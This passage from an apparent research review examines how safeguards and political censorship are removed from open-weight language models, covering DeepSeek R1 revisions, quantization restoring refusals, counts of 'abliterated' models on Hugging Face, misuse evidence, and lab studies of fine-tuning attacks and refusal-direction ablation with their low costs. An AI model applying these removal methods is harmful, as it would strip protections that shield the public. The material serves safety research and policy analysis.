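| R1 1776 | Fine-tuning on 40,000 prompts | Over 1,000 questions | Censored replies fell from about 85% to 0% | Within about 1 point on four benchmarks |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Fine-tuning on about 460,000 examples | 3,300 blocked prompts | 99.3% answered | On a par with R1 |
| Multiverse's R1 | Deleting weights, then retraining | Internal tests | Example replies | "Minimal" loss, no scores |
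| Multiverse's GLM 5.1 | Removing weights, then retraining | Internal benchmark | Response rates close to those of Llama and Mistral models | Mostly within 3 points |

None of the three companies gives the cost of its revision in these accounts. Like the sellers and developers in the safety cases, they also evaluated their own work. R1 1776 is the only one of these revisions that outsiders clearly tested at any scale, and they found faults that Perplexity had not reported.

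### Refusals that came back after compression

The most surprising of these faults came from quantization, a routine way of compressing a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Moving from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the file size and usually has little effect on the model's ability.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for subjects that models refuse to discuss. One of the models was a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, which at 16 bits answered questions on every political topic in the comparison. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system. Asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit model described the protests, while the 8-bit copy apologised and said that it could not answer. The text of the apology that the researchers print matches, word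 for word, the one that Naseh and colleagues recorded from the original R1. This makes it very likely that an old behaviour had resurfaced, rather than compression having damaged the model in some general way.

Perplexity's customers were affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed the fault by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues published their clean result in May, so they may have tested the repaired service.

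Rager and colleagues did not trace the cause, which may be the rounding of weights during compression. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, rounding to the nearest hundredth returns it to 0.50. Fine-tuning usually makes many such small changes, and compression could cancel enough of them to restore the earlier behaviour. If this is right, the weights still contained both the refusals that Perplexity had suppressed and the facts that DeepSeek had suppressed.

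This result may depend on how the model was tested. DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter R1, a smaller model that it trained to imitate the full one, refused every group of political topics in the search by Rager and colleagues, but Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15 per cent of its replies to their 10,030 questions. The teams asked different questions and ran the model differently, so the constraint in the smaller model may appear or disappear with modest changes in set-up, of which compression is only one. The full-size R1 1776 could also behave differently. Rager and colleagues concentrated on refusals, so it is still unknown whether compression brings back official statements, which make up nearly all of R1's censorship.

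Evaluators should test the copy of a model that people will use. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it ran an 8-bit copy because Z.ai appears to serve the model in that form. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, in science and mathematics, to check that compression had not reduced the model's abilities. That check was sensible, but it would not have detected a change in what the model refuses.

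### Measurements of newer models

In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a rate of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

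In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when tested in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The Chinese-language figure was about the same as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI's score of 26 per cent is compatible with SpeechMap.ai's finding that R1-0528 fully answered only one question in 50, because the two tests measured different things. CAISI counted the official claims that the model endorsed, while SpeechMap.ai counted the questions that it failed to answer. A model can dodge nearly every question and still endorse only a quarter of the claims tested. Results for DeepSeek-V3 also vary widely. Perplexity's judges, who also marked down over-sanitised replies, found censorship in about 73 per cent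 of V3's answers, while Naseh and colleagues found it in 13 per cent. Any figure for how much of a political constraint survives removal depends heavily on which of these measures the tester uses.

A model can have strong political constraints but weak safety training. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The attack used only prompts, so the result applies to the unmodified model, but it suggests that DeepSeek put more effort into its political rules than into safety training.

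Political censorship can make a model appear safer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda, included 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 protests. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like other political topics, with compliance falling by less than 10 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent of the harmless comparison claims. For models from two Chinese developers, however, censorship explained part of the low compliance that would otherwise have looked like caution about propaganda.

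Refusals may also become a less reliable sign of these constraints. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusal to reframing in models that process both images and text. If developers continue this shift, removal methods that target refusals will miss more of the constraint.

Some researchers have looked for political constraints inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies internal features, or recurring patterns of activation, linked to alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3. The researchers wrote 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as press freedom and the status of Taiwan, to measure how these features affect the models' answers. A similar test on a revised model could show whether it has lost the features or only stopped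 acting on them, which cannot be determined from its replies alone.

### Adding a political constraint

Training can add a political constraint as well as remove one. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples meant to improve reasoning, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined set using four processors. The resulting model gave censored replies to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It scored about the same in mathematics and science as a model trained without the 30 replies.

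After training on only ten official statements chosen at random, the model censored 82 per cent of the new questions. After training on ten copies of a standard refusal, it censored 98.5 per cent. A fixed refusal is therefore easier to teach than an official position, probably because the wording never changes. Nobody in this experiment tried to reverse the training, so the results don't show whether a refusal is also easier to remove.

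The added censorship also spread from Taiwan to other subjects sensitive in China, so a developer could restrict more than it meant to. Because Qwen is a Chinese model, the 30 examples may have strengthened an existing tendency, and a model without that tendency might need more examples.

The same method can give a model other political leanings. The researcher David Rozado fine-tuned one version of an OpenAI model to give left-leaning answers and another to give right-leaning answers, using modest amounts of data and computing. A person who downloads a model advertised as free of political bias therefore has little assurance that its new developer removed one bias without adding another.

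### Who decides what is neutral

Some of the disputed questions have factual answers. Soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that denies this or changes the subject is less accurate than one that reports it. Other questions depend on contested definitions. Whether Taiwan is a sovereign state depends partly on how much weight one gives to self-government versus recognition by other countries. *InfoOps Bench* carefully calls Taiwan independent "de facto", but a training set of 40,000 answers will contain many such choices of wording.

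Developers usually make these choices by comparing their models with Western ones. Multiverse treats the response rates of Llama (United States) and Mistral (France) as normal. Naseh and colleagues used o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference, and GPT-4.1 judged R1 1776's replies to be further from that reference than R1's full answers were in about 70 per cent of comparisons. Such comparisons can reasonably show whether a model answers questions as freely as its competitors do, but they can't establish that the competitors are neutral, particularly on subjects where American and Chinese interests conflict.

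Governments have their own interests too. CAISI compiled its own list of misleading narratives and announced its results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". *Hawkish AI?*, from the American think tank CSIS, advises national security organisations to fine-tune models so that their outputs fit "strategic objectives and political intent". This resembles what the Chinese government asks of DeepSeek, although an agency adjusting its own tools is different from a state setting rules for every model the public uses.

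Developers who revise a model could make their choices easier to judge by publishing the topics they selected and the answers they trained on. A reader who disagreed with the model about Taiwan could then see what the developer had trained it to say. Perplexity published R1 1776's weights but not its training answers, so outsiders have to infer the company's editorial decisions by questioning the model.

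## Counts of modified models in circulation and evidence of their misuse

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags suggested that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The tags were "uncensored", "abliterated" (hobbyists' word for refusal editing) and the name of a program that removes safeguards.

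The figure is rough because uploaders choose their own tags. It includes duplicates when several people upload compressed copies of the same model, and it includes models with misleading labels. A company that lifts only political restrictions may also use the word "uncensored", as Multiverse did for its revised R1. The figure omits modified models with uninformative tags, models on other sites, and all private copies.

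Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for 18 keywords and found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model. The keywords included "roleplay", which also catches interactive fiction models, some of which may still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a longer list of search terms, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. GPT-5 rejected 30 per cent as irrelevant, but nobody checked its decisions by hand. Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, only 3,471 held original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were blends of several models or sets of training data.

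| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Repositories left after sorting | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | More than 6,500 |

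The July count is lower than the two earlier totals because the search used fewer terms, so it is not evidence of a decline. If originals made up the same share in July as in the 10a Labs data (28 per cent), the 6,500 tagged models came from about 1,800 separate removals.

### Growth, and which models people modify

The number of new originals is the better measure of growth, because copies can multiply without anyone removing another constraint. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The jump coincided with the release of a free program that automates the work, which had previously required some knowledge of a model's internals. In its first month the program accounted for more than half of the new originals, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than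 1,055. This suggests that lack of skill had limited people more than lack of computing power, so a durability figure in GPU-hours would not have reflected the change.

Llama models made up about half of the repositories that Sokhansanj found. According to 10a Labs, Chinese models' share of new uploads rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has stayed close to half since. Most of these uploads are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide use, which seems right, since people modify the models they already have. The rise is not evidence that Qwen's refusals are easier to remove.

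The share of modified models based on Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent, and Sokhansanj suggests on this basis that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. A loss of popularity would produce the same fall, and Sokhansanj did not measure how difficult removal was for any model.

Most modified models are small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was 8.1 billion parameters, which takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range graphics card. GLM-5.3 is more than 90 times larger. Most of the thousands of models in these counts are therefore much weaker than the one that alarmed Anthropic, so counting them all equally is a poor way to measure the danger.

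Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of modified models, compared with 38.4 million for a single unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. They can be too high, because a program on a rented machine may fetch the same files every time it starts, or too low, because one person can download a model once and pass it to a hundred others. Five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the tracked downloads, so most users seem to get their copies from a handful of sources.

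### Whether the modified models comply

Sokhansanj tested the labels by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Counting partial answers as compliance, the modified models complied with an average of 80.0 per cent of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. GPT-5 graded the replies, and its verdicts on compliance matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7 per cent of a sample of 300.

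So the labels are mostly accurate, though a typical modified model still failed to help with one request in five. This average does not generalize to all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models from each family instead of sampling at random. Model size made no consistent difference to compliance, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

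Sokhansanj concludes that the modified models kept their general ability. The evidence is that only about 3 per cent of their replies were errors or nonsense, which rules out gross damage but not a moderate loss of skill. The results confirm that many removals worked, but without an ability test or the cost of removal, they can't be used to estimate durability.

### What Hugging Face removes

According to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, Hugging Face's content policy forbids content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals does not clearly break these rules, since its maker may not have designed it for attacks. The policy also lets Hugging Face act case by case against models outside the listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that this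 clause sets out no criteria or process.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same uploader still had another modified GLM-5.3 on the site, without those words in its name, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that it refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic measured after its own edit. Another uploader's version also remained, although it was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and its makers claimed that it had produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

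The October decision is easiest to explain as a judgement about marketing. GitHub, which hosts computer code, openly says that it considers how a project is marketed when it applies its rules on synthetic media and AI tools. This approach makes some sense because the same weights can serve a criminal or someone paid to test a bank's defences. But an uploader can get round it by choosing a blander name. If the first uploader's two versions of GLM-5.3 were much the same underneath, Hugging Face removed the marketing but left much the same capability available.

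Removing an original model also leaves its copies online. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, mostly on other people's accounts. One account with 936 such copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says that the models persist elsewhere, though it doesn't say how many. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gives a clearer example, in which users of another site organised to save image models that the site was about to ban, then uploaded them to Hugging Face.

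Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the constraints from a model themselves. Quoted by Stokel-Walker, he objects to giving the stripped model to everybody. Takedowns at least stop many casual users.

### Evidence of misuse

Criminals were using open models without safeguards by early 2024. *Malla* (Lin, Cui et al., 2024) investigated services that sell access to language models for malicious purposes and identified eight underlying models. At least two were open-weight models that did not refuse requests. However, two older OpenAI models, whose weights were never public, wrote better malicious code and phishing emails than the open models, so criminals who wanted good results had a reason to prefer hosted models at the time.

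The evidence from 2026 is mostly about intentions. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend models with their safeguards removed, and classed 411 of them (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious. That category covers hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards, and it includes nine dedicated malware generators. A language model classified the programs, again without a human check. Most of the programs seem to have few users, since they average about seven stars (GitHub's bookmarks) each. Someone who publishes a malware generator probably means harm, but the listing doesn't show that anyone has been attacked with it.

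Sexual deepfakes are the best-documented abuse of openly shared models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of Hugging Face's policy. These are image models trained to depict particular people, so they show what happens when harmful models circulate freely but provide little evidence about the effects of removing refusals from language models.

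In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems using tens of thousands of automated actions. Udinmwen reports in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published that model's weights, so this prominent attack did not involve a modified open model.

In early October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people who warned that such capable open models would cripple essential systems had made a testable prediction, and that it looked likely to prove wrong. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the capability people had feared in Claude Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month, with "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing problem rather than a sudden change in kind.

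A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then followed, which people in the industry named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but adds "I'm nervous about it" and concedes that "fine" was too comfortable a word for an expensive period of repairs. Lambert also cites a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. A real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page, which is one reason a dangerous flaw doesn't always lead to a serious attack.

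Black October is weak evidence against Lambert's original claim, because a disclosure means only that somebody found and reported a flaw, and defenders have been finding flaws unusually fast. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000. They also judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, but they don't connect the model to a particular attack.

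### What the lack of reported attacks can tell us

It is hard to get a full picture of how people use open-weight models, as WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out, because developers can't monitor people who run them privately. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 self-hosted language-model services reachable over the public internet. Most of these services probably run ordinary models, and the total excludes machines that accept no outside connections.

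Companies that host models can publish the cases of misuse they catch. Malicious code or a phishing email from a private copy may carry no trace of the model that wrote it, so the public record overrepresents misuse of hosted models. The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them (*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, 2026). If Saxe is right, a disproportionate share of reported misuse comes from models that careful attackers avoid.

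A lack of reported cases is better evidence against some harms than others. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that criminals are using modified models for ordinary fraud and break-ins, and that if they are, there is an 80 per cent chance that a month would pass without a publicly attributed case. After a month without one, the probability that they are using the models falls only to 44 per cent. An attack that shuts down a country's hospitals or power grid might have only a 5 per cent chance of going unnoticed, assuming that people would learn which model was responsible. If the probability of such an attack also started at 50 per cent, a month without a reported case would cut it to about 5 per cent. So Lambert had fairly good evidence that GLM-5.3 had not caused a catastrophe in its first month, but very little evidence about whether it was helping ordinary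 criminals.

A month is also a short test, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not discover a break-in for weeks. Saxe notes that AI that can help deceive people has been widely available for several years, and attackers have not completely changed how they operate. That is better evidence for gradual change than one quiet month, although more people could already write persuasive emails than build exploits.

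### Legitimate uses

The developer of the removal program behind the recent growth told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does not imply a bad purpose. The 10a Labs survey gives this some support. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of the programs it found and document-processing tools another 16 per cent. 10a Labs classed three-quarters of the programs as ambiguous, meaning they could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover the mechanism that refusal editing exploits, told Stokel-Walker he feels "a bit torn" about whether such models belong on the platform.

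Commercial models failed to help Hugging Face after the July break-in. Investigating an attack means submitting large volumes of real attack material, so in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) urges other companies to have an open model ready on their own machines before they need it. Saxe adds that defenders may gain more than attackers from capable models if they adopt them quickly, because defenders are more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it.

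These are good arguments for open models, but they only partly justify modified ones, because the model Hugging Face turned to, GLM-5.2, had few cyber refusals to remove. The case for modification is stronger with GLM-5.3, which may refuse defenders' requests as well as criminals'. We don't know how often it does, because private use hides both the benefits and the harms of modified models. Security firms could help by reporting which tasks the original GLM-5.3 refused and whether a modified copy completed them.

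## Laboratory measurements of what removal costs and why it is cheap

Laboratory experiments measure the cost of a removal together with its effect on refusals and ability, a combination mostly missing from the public cases. This research began with experiments in October 2023.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on small sets of harmful requests paired with replies that carried them out. The models were Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private but which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. The researchers then gave each model 330 new harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5, and reported the share that scored 5.

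Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Ten examples raised Llama's share from 0.3 to 50 per cent, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3 per cent. Using 100 examples instead of 50 made little difference to either model. Another set of ten examples contained nothing harmful and only taught the models to be obedient. It worked almost as well, and none of the moderation tools that the researchers tried flagged it. Screening customers' data is therefore not a reliable safeguard for a company that sells fine-tuning, and it is impossible when someone has the weights.

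Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a model ten times larger. They used one processor and spent under $200, including generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 per cent), and the modified one refused five (0.6 per cent). The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 62 to 63 per cent. This nearly meets the definition of durability, but the researchers counted refusals and did not score how useful the replies were.

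Their technique, low-rank adaptation (the LoRA of the title), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Other people can attach these to their own copies of the model as a small file. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes one of under 100 megabytes for Llama 3. It also reports removing the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one processor, for less than $2.50, and in 30 minutes with newer methods. It estimates that the computing needed for such a removal fell from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

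Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours for GLM-5.3 do not necessarily break this trend, because GLM-5.3 is about eleven times larger than these models and the $2.50 covers only one run of a method that already works. The basic finding has held up well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews experiments in which other teams removed safeguards with 100 malicious examples, and removed GPT-4's with 340. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues found that each of 21 open-weight models was vulnerable to at least one highly effective attack.

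### Losing refusals through harmless training

The 2023 experiments also included ordinary training material. One pass of training on Alpaca, a standard collection of harmless instructions, raised the share of replies with the worst score from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama.

Later work confirmed the effect but found that its size varies widely. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama model to summarise conversations, which raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. Training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3 per cent. Google's Gemma stayed below 3 per cent after either kind of training.

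At the other extreme, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples that contained only safe replies. The model's compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from almost nothing to 86 per cent. The content of the examples can hardly explain this, since many of them were explicit refusals. It seems that almost any training can disrupt refusals if it is intensive enough.

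*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) also found that safeguards lasted longer when the examples used for the original safety training differed from those in the later fine-tuning. A developer that publishes weights can't control this, because it doesn't know what its users will train the model on.

Repair can also require few examples. In the 2023 experiments, mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful share from 91.8 to 23 per cent, still far above its original level. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report fully restoring the safeguards of damaged models with a single safety example, without a loss of utility, in tests on five models. A hospital that noticed it had accidentally weakened its model could apparently repair it with very few examples. This doesn't prevent deliberate removal, because someone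 who wanted the refusals gone won't restore them. But if one example can restore refusals and ten can remove them, the difference between a model that refuses and one that complies is probably small.

### The first few words of an answer

According to the 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, most of that difference lies in how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in reply to 96.1 per cent of harmful requests. Each fragment of text depends on those before it, so

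*P*(harmful answer) = *P*(harmful opening) × *P*(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Safety training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safety training starts a harmful answer with probability 0.5 and continues it with probability 0.9, so the product is 0.45. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model appears very safe. Raising the first probability back to 0.5 restores the harmful behaviour in full.

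Several of their measurements fit this account. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to each fragment of harmful answers before and after safety training, and found that these differed mainly over the first few fragments. They also supplied the opening of a refusal to the version of Llama 2 without safety training. Its harmful replies fell from 68.6 to as little as 2.1 per cent, so pre-training had already taught it how to continue a refusal. Then they trained the safety-trained version on 100 harmful examples. After six training steps, its harmful replies had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and the probabilities had changed most for the opening fragments.

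In the most convincing test, the researchers repeated the harmful training but limited how much it could change the first five fragments of each reply. The rate of harmful replies was 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the limit. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose this limit on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

Ordinary training seems to produce shallow refusals. People who write training examples don't include answers that start to help with a crime and then stop, and reinforcement learning rarely penalises harmful continuations because the model has learned never to begin them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theorem that training has little effect on the later parts of an answer, which stay close to what pre-training made them, because a model tends to continue in the way the answer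 began. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for all the usual training methods.

Safety training can, however, change more than the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and 100th fragments. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design that spreads the change across an assessment that the model writes before it decides whether to answer. Models also still recognise harm after they have started a harmful answer, although ordinary training has not taught them to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that if researchers insert the marker that normally opens a reply partway through a harmful answer and read the activations there, the signs of this recognition are clearer the further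 the answer has gone.

Deeper training alone does not make refusals durable either. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. When they supplied the first 40 tokens of such an answer, the model continued it 4.5 per cent of the time, down from 57 per cent. It also stayed safer after fine-tuning on harmless data, but training on harmful examples could still remove its refusals. Shallowness helps to explain why removal takes so few steps, but more training can also change the weights that produce a deeper constraint.

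### A direction in the activations

Refusal editing relies on a different discovery, about a model's activations. These are the lists of thousands of numbers that a model produces at each stage of processing a request, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activations that harmful and harmless requests produced in 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in this space that largely controlled refusal. When they removed the activations' component along that direction, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added more of it, the model refused harmless ones; Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

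A permanent change to the weights has the same effect as erasing the direction each time the model runs. It requires no examples of harmful replies and costs less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points in all five. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test's questions come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

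The edit did not always remove refusal completely. With Meta's standing safety instructions, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with only 4.4 per cent of 159 harmful requests, compared with 62.9 per cent without them. The instructions offer little protection, because anyone running the model can delete them, but the difference suggests that refusal in Llama 2 had more than one source. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, the instructions hardly changed the compliance rate.

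Later studies also found more than one source of refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several directions that influence refusal independently, though directions found later in the search had weaker effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or information. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing the activations along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour, apparently because they share a common core.

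Refusing is also separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and showed that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same separation in models that have lost refusals through harmless training.

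Refusal therefore depends on a few directions rather than one, but the practical conclusion still holds. A few directions are a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, and refusal editing still worked on GLM-5.3 in 2026. The method occasionally fails. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't find a usable direction in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, although that model already complied with about three-quarters of dangerous requests.

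The two explanations are compatible. Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction at the point where a model has read the request and is about to reply, just before the opening words that Qi and colleagues found important. Both groups may be describing the same early decision, which Arditi and colleagues saw in the activations and Qi and colleagues saw in the text.

Neither explanation was designed for political constraints like those in DeepSeek's R1, which mostly recites official positions instead of refusing. Reciting the official history of Taiwan is already an answer, so erasing R1's refusal direction would probably leave most of that behaviour in place. This may be one reason why Perplexity and Microsoft retrained R1 on tens or hundreds of thousands of examples.

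### Why ability survives

Refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and compliance separately. To test knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For each question, they recorded which of the four options the model rated most probable as its first word, which gave them an answer even if the model would have refused to reply. To test compliance, they used openly dangerous requests, including 283 about biological weapons. As released, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73 per cent on the biology questions and complied with almost none of the biology requests. After refusal editing, it scored 74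 per cent and complied with 98 per cent. The edit added no knowledge of biology, so the released model must already have had it.

The imbalance between pre-training and safety training may also make refusals less stable. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists "elasticity" among the proposed causes of accidental loss. This is the idea that further training tends to move a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour, because it saw far more data in pre-training. Elasticity could explain why even training on examples of refusals can weaken refusals, but it is not yet known how much each proposed cause contributes.

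The method of removal affects how much ability survives. After training on 51 harmful examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama still scored 73 per cent on the biology questions, but the quality of its answers to 100 harmless trivia questions fell from 93 to 70 per cent. With refusal editing, the quality of its trivia answers was 92 per cent. If utility were measured by trivia, the fine-tuned model would exceed the 10 per cent limit and the edited one would stay well within it. The damage was smaller in larger models, with the 405-billion-parameter Llama falling only from 97 to 92 per cent.

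### How the safety gap changes with size

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its score on the weapons questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. The table gives their biology results for training on 51 harmful examples, with products calculated from the published scores.

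| Model | Knowledge, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product before | Product after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
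| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 75% → 75% | 43% → 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 84% → 84% | 21% → 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

They conclude that the gap widens as models grow. That is broadly right, but the gap depends on both how dangerous a model is after removal and how well its developer guarded it beforehand. In the Llama family, capability after removal rises with each increase in size, but the gap does not, because the 70-billion-parameter model already complied with 18 per cent of dangerous requests before removal. Among the Qwen models, the gap widens largely because the small ones refused so little that there was hardly anything to remove. The smallest complied less after the removal training, which seems to have damaged it.

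For a decision about publishing weights, how a model behaves after its constraints are removed is more useful to know than how much its behavior changed. A model with weak constraints changes little when they are removed, but that doesn't make it safer.

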